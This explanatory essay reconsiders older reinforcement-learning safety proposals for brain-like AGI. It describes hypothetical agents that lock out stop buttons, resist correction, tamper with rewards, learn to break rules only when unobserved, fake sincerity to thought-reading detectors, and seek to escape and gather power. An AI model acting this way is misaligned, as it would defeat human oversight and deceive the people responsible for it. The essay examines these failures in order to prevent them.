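# Alignment proposals from the reinforcement-learning era, reconsidered for brain-like AGI

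## The kind of agent in question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical signal, the reward. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, learned in large part this way. Between about 2010 and 2020, much of the research on the safety of advanced AI took a reinforcement-learning agent as its model. This research produced proposals for keeping such an agent under control, including penalties for side effects, designs that leave an agent indifferent to whether people switch it off, and objectives that cover only the near future. Interest in these proposals faded after the arrival of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, whose abilities come mostly from predicting human text. Some researchers nevertheless expect the most capable future systems to be reinforcement learners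 that work roughly as the human brain does. What the older proposals would achieve with such an agent depends on how it works.

### States, actions and rewards

In the standard description of reinforcement learning, an agent and an environment affect each other step by step. At each step the environment is in some *state*. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. The agent's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

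"Over time" needs a precise meaning, and the *return* supplies it. The return from step t is the sum of all later rewards, each multiplied by a power of the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G(t) = r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a reward of 20 loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each step of delay, so it counts as about 14.6 after three steps and about 10.6 after six. The designers choose the discount factor. A factor near 0 makes the agent act almost entirely for the next reward, while a factor near 1 makes distant rewards weigh nearly as much as close ones.

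The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. Reward and value often differ. A chess player who sacrifices a queen receives no reward for that move but may reach a position of very high value.

### An agent in a laboratory

Suppose a chemical laboratory has an agent handle its orders. Its programmers wrote a reward that rises with the speed and completeness of each delivery and depends on nothing else. For a given order, the agent can choose among three plans (the numbers are invented).

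| Plan | What the agent does | Reward | How often staff would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Follows the usual procedure | 10 | 95% |
| Shortcut | Works faster by using up a solvent that other groups share | 14 | 4.9% |
| Override | Locks out the stop button and runs the equipment without a break | 20 | 0.1% |

The stop button stands for any way people can halt or correct the agent while it runs. Overriding the button earns the agent the most reward because nobody can then stop it, and a pause would delay the work.

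An agent that copied the staff would earn 0.95 × 10 + 0.049 × 14 + 0.001 × 20, or about 10.2 per order, and would lock out the stop button about once in a thousand orders. An agent that chose the plan with the highest reward would earn 20 and lock it out every time.

### The parts of a model-based agent

Some reinforcement learners adjust their policy directly from experience, without predicting their surroundings. A model-based agent also learns to predict its surroundings and uses those predictions to plan. It has four main parts.

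The *world model* predicts what will happen next, and it learns by comparing its predictions with what then happens. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of a health assistant that considers recommending a local gym. Its world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change, and what the user would say in reply. The part of the world model that predicts people is the human model, which will matter a good deal for some of the safety proposals. A capable world model also includes the agent itself and its likely actions.

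The *reward module* is the code, written by the programmers, that outputs the reward. In a chess program, it can be as short as a test for checkmate.

The *value function*, often called the critic, is a learned estimate of how good a state or plan is, trained by the reward signal. In *My AGI Threat Model*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, its input is the world model's internal variables, so even an abstract idea such as differentiating both sides of an equation acquires a value. In the laboratory, the idea "nobody will interrupt this run" could acquire one too.

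The *planner* proposes courses of action, uses the world model to predict their results and the value function to score them, and chooses among them. Together, these parts make a single decision as follows.

1. An order comes in, and the world model updates its estimate of the present state: the stock, the equipment, who is on duty.
2. The planner proposes the standard plan. The world model predicts delivery tomorrow afternoon, and the value function scores the plan at 10.
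3. The planner proposes the shortcut. The world model predicts an earlier delivery, an empty solvent bottle and an annoyed colleague. The value function scores the plan at 14, because in the agent's experience an empty bottle has never cost it any reward.
4. The planner proposes the override, which the agent has never tried. The world model can still predict its results from what it knows about locks, machines and staff, and the value function scores it at 20.
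5. The planner keeps the override and the agent takes the first action in it.
6. The order ships and the reward module outputs 20.
7. The learning algorithms correct the value function by any error in its score, and the world model by any error in its predictions.

The correction of the value function usually follows a rule of the *temporal-difference* type. If V is the old estimate, r the reward that arrived, V′ the estimated value of the next state and α a small learning rate, then the new estimate is

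V + α·(r + γ·V′ − V).

If the value function had scored the override at only 16, then with α = 0.1 and no further reward to come, the new estimate would be 16 + 0.1 × (20 − 16) = 16.4. Byrnes assumes a future system would use some generalization of this rule.

Planning with a model differs from plain trial and error at step 4. The agent locked out the stop button on its first attempt, without any earlier success to reinforce the behavior. The value function, not the reward module, scored the plans when the agent chose, so the agent can pursue something other than what the programmers wrote.

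### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly a system that can work things out and get things done in any field, as people and human societies can. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), an online series he was still revising in 2026, Byrnes considers what would happen if someone built an AGI on principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. His definition includes systems whose engineers copied those principles from neuroscience and systems whose engineers discovered them independently. He does not recommend building such an AGI and treats it as a danger to prepare for.

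His central claim about the brain is that it runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented as software. An essay in the magazine Asterisk divides the brain into two subsystems. The "learning subsystem", made up mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts with almost nothing useful and learns throughout life. The "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem: pain is bad, food is good when one is hungry, company is good after loneliness. In software, the learning subsystem corresponds to the world model, planner and value function, and the steering subsystem to the reward module.

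A fixed circuit cannot have a built-in concept of a "colleague" or an "admired scientist", yet people feel shame when they blunder in front of one. Byrnes explains this with learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal of the steering subsystem from activity in the learning subsystem. One predicts how good or bad the current thought is overall, so it is closely related to the value function, and others predict reactions such as goosebumps or crying. Through these predictors, the reward in a brain can depend on what the animal is thinking, whereas the textbook reward depends only on states and actions. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to decide which kind of reward to build.

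Evolution produced the brain's steering subsystem, but programmers would write its counterpart in a brain-like AGI, and they could put any code they liked into what Byrnes calls the reward function slot. He expects that the wrong code would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare, even if it learned the way humans do. His announcement *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* illustrates this with MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games and video games with a learned model. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would not develop a sense of justice on its own.

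A brain-like AGI would also learn continually, so there would be no final, frozen version to test and approve. Programmers can design what Byrnes calls the childhood environment, but sooner or later the system works in the real world and keeps changing there. He expects its eventual habits to depend much more on the reward function and the real world than on its upbringing. An agent that chose the standard plan in every laboratory trial might discover the override six months after deployment, and the discovery would immediately change its values.

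Byrnes lists opponents of the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, including most evolutionary psychologists and a school of cognitive scientists around Joshua Tenenbaum, who think the cortex has much more inborn structure. The essay in Asterisk, which is sympathetic, describes the theory as far from validated in its details. It also cites a 2023 study in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had put its specific instructions there, although other theories could also explain it. The anatomical dispute matters less for the safety proposals, because their success depends on the learned world model, the written reward, the planning and the continual learning, and an engineer could combine all of these even if Byrnes were wrong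 about the cortex.

### Language models and the change of subject

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. Its competence is basically skill at continuing text as a person would, and Byrnes holds that the abilities of present models still come overwhelmingly from this imitation. A model trained only on the laboratory's past records would tend to write each of the staff's plans about as often as the staff did, so the override would appear in about one in a thousand orders.

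Developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model learns to produce answers that human raters prefer. Silver and Sutton point out that this method could do without value functions because human experts judged the answers. After training, the weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) normally stay fixed. A model can carry information through a conversation and even keep notes between conversations, but Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, does not accept this as learning in the full sense. When asked about it in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he answered that "their weights never change".

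The difference is one of degree, and it has narrowed. DeepSeek trained a model to reason by rewarding it for success without specifying how to achieve it. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human proofs, generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Coding assistants now learn in part from running their code and observing the result.

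When the safety proposals appeared, the leading examples were purer reinforcement learners. They had reached or passed human level at backgammon, Go, Atari video games and StarCraft II, always in a simulator with a precisely defined reward. People who worked with them had seen programs earn reward in ways their designers never intended. Researchers relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Byrnes recalls that when his series first appeared, in early 2022, he hardly needed to argue that this happens. The usual remedy was to switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. This fails once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, as the laboratory agent does with the override, and many of the proposals were attempts to solve that problem.

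A coding assistant asked to make sure that a file has no memory leaks will normally look for the leaks, although deleting the whole file would meet the request to the letter. Byrnes grants that such models sometimes do cheat in this way, but experience with chatbots persuaded many people that a system that follows instructions with common sense was no longer a distant goal. Proposals for restraining a single-minded reward maximizer then seemed to address a machine that nobody was building. Byrnes replies that the good behavior comes from imitation, which also limits how far a system can get beyond what people already know, so anyone who abandons imitation to go further loses the safety too.

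### How likely is such an agent?

Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could come sooner or later, and little of his argument depends on this estimate. He is more confident that language models will not become general intelligences. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it over years to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention, and he thinks today's models fall far short.

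Others reach similar conclusions by different arguments. Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that learning from human data was approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents that learn from long streams of their own experience would soon become dominant. In the podcast interview, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has also proposed a route to human-level AI that does not go through language models. According to the essay in Asterisk, his proposal overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture.

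Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised around one billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning. The funding shows that serious people are trying to build something close to the agent described here, but it is weaker evidence that they will succeed. Sutton was also speaking on an investment firm's podcast, on a day when he had talked to his hosts about investing.

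Many researchers, by contrast, think that a large enough language model may need neither continual learning nor an explicit world model. If they are right, the essay in Asterisk concedes, Byrnes's account of the brain has little to offer AI safety. The rapid improvement of language-model agents during 2026, above all at programming, is evidence for their view and against any confident forecast that these systems will soon level off. The forecast by Silver and Sutton is harder to judge. Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, as they recommended, but the agents still start from models that learned from human text. AlphaProof, their best example, learned from a perfect checker, which few tasks outside mathematics and code have. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learners never moved from simulators with a clear reward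 to the open-ended real world.

A single agent can also combine the two kinds of system. Silver and Sutton observe that an agent may use a language model in its planning, to choose actions or to simulate and evaluate their consequences. The language model could serve as the world model, with a planner around it and a separate reward module that scores the predicted results. In the laboratory, the language model would describe what happens if someone locks out the stop button, the reward module would return 20, and the planner would choose the override, even though the language model alone would hardly ever have suggested it. Such a system has the written reward and the planning of a brain-like agent, but it learns continually only if its builders let the weights keep changing. Its language model also provides a ready-made estimate of what the staff would do, though whether an agent can draw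 faithful samples of human behavior from its own model is a difficult question.

Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts. For example, if a user asks for help with fitness, a neural network turns heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's later satisfaction corrects that reward. The programmers write the procedure that produces the reward, and training determines what the agent is rewarded for.

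## The gap between the reward function and the goals the agent learns

Most safety proposals from the reinforcement-learning era assume an agent that maximizes whatever function its designers give it. If the assumption holds, the designers can make the agent safer by changing the function, for instance by adding a penalty. In a brain-like agent, the reward function is more loosely connected to what the agent pursues, because the reward only trains the value function that judges plans. The agent then pursues the goal it has learned.

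### Where a safety measure can go

If the programmers want the laboratory agent to leave the stop button alone, they can change its reward module, how it evaluates plans, or its world model.

The programmers could change the reward module to deduct 15 points whenever the agent locks out the button, so that the override earns 5 instead of 20. But the agent has never tried the override, so its value function still scores the plan at 20, and the agent locks out the button. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score then falls to 18.5, and it takes five lockouts to fall below the shortcut's 14. Telling the agent about the deduction may not help, because rewards change the value function only when the agent receives them. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes compares this with addiction, because people get hooked on a drug by trying it, not by hearing that it exists. The programmers could stage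 the lockouts in a simulator, but they would then rely on the agent applying what it learned there to the real laboratory.

Alternatively, they could apply the deduction while the agent is choosing. The planner would score the override at 20 − 15 = 5, and the agent would reject it without ever having tried it. Approval-directed agents also evaluate plans before acting, scoring each one by how a person would rate it. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) describes another version, in which the programmers search the agent's world model for the variables that stand for a concept such as "human flourishing" and set the value function to score that concept very highly. It is hard to tell what the variables stand for, though. They might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing", or saying them in a YouTube video. Continued training may also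 undo the change. Each time the agent silences a minor alarm and the order earns more than the value function predicted, training raises the score of similar plans, perhaps including the override.

Other proposals need to use the agent's world model to answer a question, such as what the staff would do in the agent's place. A brain-like agent learns its world model from scratch, so the model's variables are unlabeled. In a comment on his essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says one obstacle is finding which variables, if any, correspond to a human or to human values. The programmers also can't simply write in a convenient belief. If they made the model predict that every lockout fails, learning would correct the prediction as soon as the agent saw one succeed.

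### Wireheading and the current utility function

In a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, rats could press a button that stimulated the pleasure center of their brains through an electrode. They soon pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers use "wireheading" to describe an agent gaining reward by manipulating the reward signal instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function itself from tampering with the information that reaches it, for instance by covering a camera.

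Tampering with the function pays because of what a standard agent maximizes. At time k it chooses its actions to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R(S(k+1); Θ(k+1)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k+2)) + …

Here S(t) is the state of the world at time t and Θ(t) stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. Since future settings appear in the sum, changing them is one way to raise it. The remedy is to judge every future state by the settings in force now:

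R(S(k+1); Θ(k)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k)) + …

If the laboratory agent could reprogram its reward module to output 1,000 for every order, the first formula would give that plan a value of 1,000 per order, while the second would count only the reward the present code assigns to the deliveries. More generally, under the second approach the agent judges plans by its current utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Everitt and colleagues say that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this, in 2007, and name Daniel Dewey (2011) among those who developed it.

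A small grid world illustrates the remedy. In it, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The settings wrongly reward rocks at the start. A user corrects them if the agent passes by, and the agent can also flip them by stepping on them.

| Agent | How it judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
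| Current function, foreseeing changes | By its present settings, allowing for the fact that later settings will steer its later actions | Avoids the user and the settings, and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignoring changes | By its present settings, as if they would steer all its later actions | Does not avoid the user or flip the settings, and gathers diamonds as intended |

Judging outcomes by the current reward function removes the agent's motive to inflate its reward, but an agent that foresees changes to the function gains a motive to resist correction. The guarantees also hold only if the reward function's settings don't directly affect the rest of the world, since an agent might otherwise alter them to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on the settings. If the agent foresees changes, the settings must also carry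 no information about what will happen, or it might alter them to learn something from the user's reaction.

A brain-like agent already has something similar, because it evaluates its plans with its present value function. In Byrnes's example, someone thinks the moon is wonderful, and a supervillain threatens to blow it up. That person would not alter their own mind to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because the plan is worthless by their present values. A reader replied that humans fail at this all the time.

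The protection applies to whatever the value function favors, good or bad. It also fails if the agent tampers by accident. The rats did not need to want the electrode beforehand, since one press was enough to start training them to want it. A brain-like agent's world model includes the agent, so the agent is likely to foresee changes to its values and, like the second agent in the table, to avoid being corrected. Using the reward module instead of the value function to evaluate imagined futures is not straightforward either. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this remedy is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward function. A module that takes sensor readings as input may be unable to evaluate a future that exists only in the variables of a world model. Everitt and colleagues analyze only whether the training objective is sound, not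 what the trained agent pursues.

### Does the agent want reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner questions whether trained agents aim at reward at all. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he describes reward as a signal that strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. In the essay's main example, as recounted by a reader of *Reward button alignment*, a person presses a reward button each time an agent puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the agent's thoughts about putting trash away, so it comes to value doing that. When it later has the chance to press the button itself, it declines because pressing it would change its values.

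The same reader concluded that this would not hold for a model-based agent, which would probably maximize reward by default. Byrnes disagreed. He expects an advanced model-based agent to model its own values and prefer to keep them, even when changing them would bring more reward. He reads Turner as mostly thinking of algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a world model, and as denying that an agent must come to want its reward button pressed. Byrnes claims only that programmers can produce that desire if they try, and he thinks his claim and Turner's are both correct.

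Byrnes and Turner differ more over how long a learned goal lasts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that continued training brings the agent's desires ever closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. The agent can slow this by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, a strategy Byrnes calls deliberate incomplete exploration. He has always avoided cigarettes for this reason. Turner's view therefore fits a model-based agent that understands early on what would change its values and can avoid it. An agent that keeps running into the errors in its reward will probably come to exploit them.

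Both outcomes cause problems for anyone designing a safety measure. A reader of Byrnes's *Reward function design* points out that a recent method for giving AI systems goals that permit shutdown works only if the system optimizes for its reward. An agent like Turner's could have the right reward function and still not learn such goals.

### Byrnes's argument against behaviorist rewards

A behaviorist reward depends only on outward behavior or the state of the world. Almost all rewards in the research literature are behaviorist, including scores for winning a game and ratings from a model trained on examples of good and bad conduct. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that any such reward will eventually produce a brain-like AGI that behaves well while secretly looking for a chance to do serious harm.

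1. The agent cannot learn a rule without sometimes breaking it, and no reward based on behavior catches every breach. Some breaches, especially borderline ones, go unnoticed and earn reward.
2. The reward therefore supports "follow the rules" inconsistently, and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently.
3. A capable learner ends up with the motive that predicts its reward better.
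4. The motive spreads from petty cases to grave ones. Flattery shades into manipulation, and leaving out a fact that was barely worth mentioning shades into covering one's tracks.
5. Escape is useful for almost any goal. A copy of the agent on the internet could gather money and computing power, then use them for whatever the original wants, from a better scientific paper to a higher game score.
6. So the agent would like to escape if it were confident that nobody would notice, and it would hide this if asked.

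The conclusion concerns what the agent wants. Byrnes does not claim that it would ever get the opportunity.

Uneven enforcement leads to a sneaky motive only if the agent can tell when the penalty will apply. Suppose the laboratory agent receives the 15-point deduction for only nine lockouts in ten, because the log that records them is sometimes offline. On average the override then earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5, less than the standard plan, and an agent that could not predict the state of the log would learn to leave the button alone. An agent with a good world model can predict it, so its value function learns two separate scores for the override, 5 when the log is running and 20 when it is not.

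### Objections and replies

Byrnes argues that catching and punishing the agent more often, for instance with honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), would not remove its desire to misbehave. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If one day the guards are gone, the front door is open and a bus is waiting to leave the country, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. Punishment taught him which attempts fail, but he still wants freedom. Similarly, a caught agent would conclude that this particular opportunity was a bad one. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a check.

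A trained reward model gives strange scores to unfamiliar inputs, and the agent would discover them, even if the model seems more thorough than human overseers. Penalizing anything unfamiliar would also stop the agent from having new ideas, making it much less capable. One commenter proposed making the reward model cautious by subtracting perhaps five standard deviations of its uncertainty from its estimate. If it rated an odd new plan at 14 with a standard deviation of 1, the agent would receive 9 and would do better with the usual plan at 10. It could then study the new plan safely until the uncertainty shrank, so caution need not rule out new ideas. This helps when the model's uncertainty is high, but a concealed lockout looks like an ordinary delivery, so the model's uncertainty about it would be low.

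Byrnes points out that present systems already learn exceptions when rewards require them. For example, MuZero's value function can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. This is his reply to another objection, that learning favors simple patterns and "follow the rules" is simpler than a rule with an exception for unobserved moments. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he adds that avoiding misleading someone and avoiding getting caught both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects the agent to learn first to avoid getting caught, since the other person's annoyance gives immediate feedback.

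Alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes grants that AI assistants might stop an agent of similar ability from sliding far toward scheming, but he expects the motive to scheme to form anyway because the assistants would still miss some breaches. Safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent cannot systematically exploit them. He also thought Byrnes was assuming perfect abilities for the hostile AI but flawed ones for the helpful AIs. Shah argued that the assistants need not be schemers themselves, because people could start with a human overseer and use each trustworthy assistant to help train the next. Byrnes accepted this as a valid answer to what he had written and revised the passage, though he doubts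 the approach for other reasons.

Shah also argued that because training rewards an action only for results within some period, an agent should want power only if power is useful within that period. These periods are short today, and myopic training would deliberately keep them short. Byrnes replied that a model-based planner's horizon does not depend on its training history, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. This is a good reply for brain-like agents, because an idea learned over minutes can lead the value function to favor a plan that takes decades. It does not show that the agent will form such plans, and Shah thought longer time limits supported only the conclusion that "this might happen", not that failure is certain.

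Chatbots also get behaviorist training, but they do not seem to want to launch coups. Byrnes thinks this is because their abilities come mostly from imitation, and because developers keep the later reward training weak and focused on short tasks. He notes that models given more reward training on checkable answers have often lied and cheated.

The argument makes a strong case that a capable agent will learn to distinguish breaches that get caught from those that don't. The claim that small breaches will lead to a taste for world takeover has much weaker support because it rests on analogies, such as a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and then wants to go to outer space. Most people have broken minor rules without wanting a coup, but Byrnes would say that human rewards are not behaviorist, so ordinary human experience cannot settle the question. One commenter proposed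 an experiment in which a small agent learns to use information but sometimes sees information it should leave alone, such as the tests a coding agent will have to pass. Researchers could then vary the reward and measure how quickly misbehavior takes over.

### Would a reward that reads thoughts do better?

Byrnes instead proposes a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. The laboratory's reward module might check the world model's variables for the idea "nobody will be able to stop this run" and make the deduction whenever that idea is part of a plan, whether or not the log is running. A commenter objected that an imperfect reward of this kind would fail in the same way. The training would still support "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", and getting away with it would now include faking the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, because curiosity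 rewards also depend on the agent's thoughts and make the problem worse.

His later answer concerns when learning happens. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a supernatural being who offers him a bubble tea in exchange for letting it destroy a planet of happy aliens, and promises that nobody will ever know. He would refuse, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself unpleasant. On his theory, the brain trains a detector for the presence of other people. It learns only while a person can be seen or heard, but it still responds to thoughts about people when nobody is there. Most of us therefore do not gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when we would benefit.

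In the laboratory, this would keep unobserved lockouts from training the detector to ignore them. But the value function still learns from the total reward, so a plan that locks out the button under a description the detector misses would earn the full 20, and training would favor it. The commenter's objection therefore still partly holds. The designers do gain an advantage, because hiding an act from the staff takes ordinary planning skill, which the agent needs for its work anyway, whereas an agent that deliberately planned to hide a thought from the detector would probably have to think it, and the detector might catch it then. The agent could still find evasive ways of thinking by trial and error.

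The human example is also less reassuring than it looks. One commenter observed that people lived alongside slaves for most of history without much compassion, and suggested that culture accounts for more of morality than innate drives do. In *My AGI safety research*, his December 2025 review of the year, Byrnes worried that human social instincts may have good effects only in agents that run at human speed, within a human society where no one has overwhelming power. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* also considers that the agent might care about the wrong set of beings, or that its desires about outcomes might eventually overwhelm its desires to be honest and helpful.

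### The dilemma over updating

A brain-like agent has separate learning algorithms for what is true and for what is good, so if continued training teaches it to exploit errors in the reward, the programmers could freeze its value function and let its world model keep learning. Byrnes grants that this might make the agent less capable, depending on how much it relies on learned habits rather than planning. If the value function does need some updates, he thinks the programmers could probably keep the resulting desires too weak to outweigh the ones that matter for safety, so the agent could still be very capable.

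A frozen value function still scores ideas, however, and the ideas change as the world model learns. Suppose the programmers freeze the laboratory agent's value function once the agent reliably prefers runs that the staff can stop. A year later, the agent sends most of its work to outside laboratories, and the staff's stop button halts the agent's own equipment but not theirs. It is unclear whether the staff can "stop" such a run, and the value function's preference may follow either meaning of the word. Byrnes calls this problem concept extrapolation.

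Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because words like "flourishing" and "helpfulness" largely mean "good". When a person asks whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they consult their own moral reactions, so the concept seems to extend well to new cases. An agent with a frozen preference has no such reactions. A commenter doubted this, since models such as Claude already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from their training. Byrnes had already answered a similar point by arguing that internet text is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it, so these cases are less new to the models than they look. He admits that his expectation of blatant failures is more a feeling than a crisp argument.

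Stopping training at the right moment does not solve the problem. Early stopping helps in ordinary machine learning because a model learns the true pattern before it starts fitting noise, but here the agent may learn the bad pattern first, such as avoiding getting caught. Byrnes thinks a useful scheme would have to block some updates and allow others, as he believes the brain does with social feelings. Another hope is to give the agent a goal so precise that new knowledge cannot make it ambiguous. He knows of no goal that is that precise, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and also useful for defending against other dangerous AIs.

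The agent may also stop its own updates, by avoiding certain experiences or by changing its own code. This locks in its current values, which helps if they are good and does harm if they are bad. Those values could depend on the order of its early experiences or even on the random numbers used in training. By December 2025, Byrnes saw editing desires directly and designing a better reward as two ends of a spectrum, and wrote, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks."

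### A goal that programmers could install

Byrnes does think some goals are easy to install. His example is a large button on a wall that triggers the reward. He expects a brain-like AGI to want people to press it if the AGI already understands the world reasonably well, sees each press on video, receives the reward just afterwards a few times, and has weak or no competing rewards. The learning algorithm can easily credit the press because it is a visible event that reliably comes right before the reward. Being helpful has no comparable event for the algorithm to credit. The agent also doesn't need millions of repetitions, since a person needs only one delicious meal to return to a restaurant.

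Some commenters doubted that the agent's desire for button presses would last. Human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and an agent that reflected on itself might also want to lose its desire, or come to want something similar to a button press instead. Byrnes answered that addicts have other drives that oppose the craving, which is why the programmers must first remove such drives from the agent. He added that continual learning would correct a mistaken version of the goal, because only the real button brings the reward.

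The programmers could then offer to press the button in exchange for work. In his example, they give the AGI a bank account with $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw a billion dollars from the account. They wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, so that lawyers and accountants can look for wrongdoing. The arrangement works only while the agent can't seize the button, manipulate the people in charge of it or get a copy of itself out. Once it can do any of these, it has reason to remove anyone who might interfere.

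Hiding the button would remove the obvious target and might make completing a task satisfying in itself, but Byrnes expects the agent to learn to value seeming to complete the task, for the reasons in his argument about behaviorist rewards. He also considers using the visible button for a limited time to get research on better ways of aligning AI, with two copies of the agent debating each proposal. One commenter thought reward-seeking agents might be easier to manage in such a transitional period. Byrnes calls the idea "not completely crazy" but expects it to fail, because both debaters would benefit from taking control of the buttons, which he thinks would be easier than solving alignment.

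## Safe interruptibility, or learning that interruptions do not distort

Whatever goal an agent learns, people will sometimes need to stop it while it is still learning, for instance to keep a robot from driving off a ledge. The agent also learns from each stop. If stops repeatedly reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid the places where people stop it, or to disable the stop button. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), looked for learning algorithms that would do neither. They assumed that the reward function was already correct for the task, so only the interruptions could make the agent learn the wrong behavior.

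### The definition

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains someone shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. These interruptions unintentionally change the task by giving the robot a reason to stay inside.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior, so that it does not look like part of the task. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

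- an initiation function I, which decides from the history h whether an interruption should begin, for example because an operator has sent a signal;
- an interruption policy π_INT, which the agent follows during the interruption, such as standing still or backing away from the ledge;
- a probability θ that the agent obeys when the initiation function calls for an interruption.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, it takes action a with probability

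θ·I(h)·π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a|h).

The probability θ has to start below 1 because a robot that always stopped at the door would never find out what carrying is worth. θ then rises toward 1 as the robot learns.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some such rising θ lets it learn the best policy for a world without interruptions. More precisely, if the interruptions ended, its ordinary policy would in the long run earn as much as the best possible policy from the same point onward.

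### Learning from a rainy morning

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for carrying a box and 6 for sorting. Once outside, it can either carry a box or return empty-handed for a reward of 0, and an interruption forces it to return empty-handed. Future rewards are not discounted.

Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the behavior the agent follows, including interruptions. It moves each action's score toward the reward plus the score of the next action the agent took. After the robot goes outside, its next action is carrying on dry mornings and returning on rainy ones. The score for going outside therefore settles around 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot stays indoors, where it earns 6.

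Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn the value of the best behavior while the agent does something else. It moves each score toward the reward plus the score of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. With a learning rate of 0.1, one rainy morning lowers Sarsa's score for going outside from 10 to 9, but Q-learning's score stays at 10 because carrying is still the best thing to do outside.

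Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible by having it learn from the action its own policy would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A real laboratory, where an agent can break something irreplaceable, does not meet these conditions.

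The Q-learning robot keeps going outside and earns 5 on average when it could earn 6. The designers accept this loss because they want the boxes brought in. But the robot also learns nothing from being stopped. If the staff stop the laboratory agent because it is using up their solvent, a safely interruptible agent will still score the shortcut at 14, so the programmers have to correct the reward separately.

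### Forced action or ordinary event

Q-learning's protection depends on how the algorithm records an interruption. The robot above recorded that it returned empty-handed. If it had recorded that it tried to carry a box and got nothing, the score for carrying would have fallen to 5, and the Q-learning robot would have moved indoors too.

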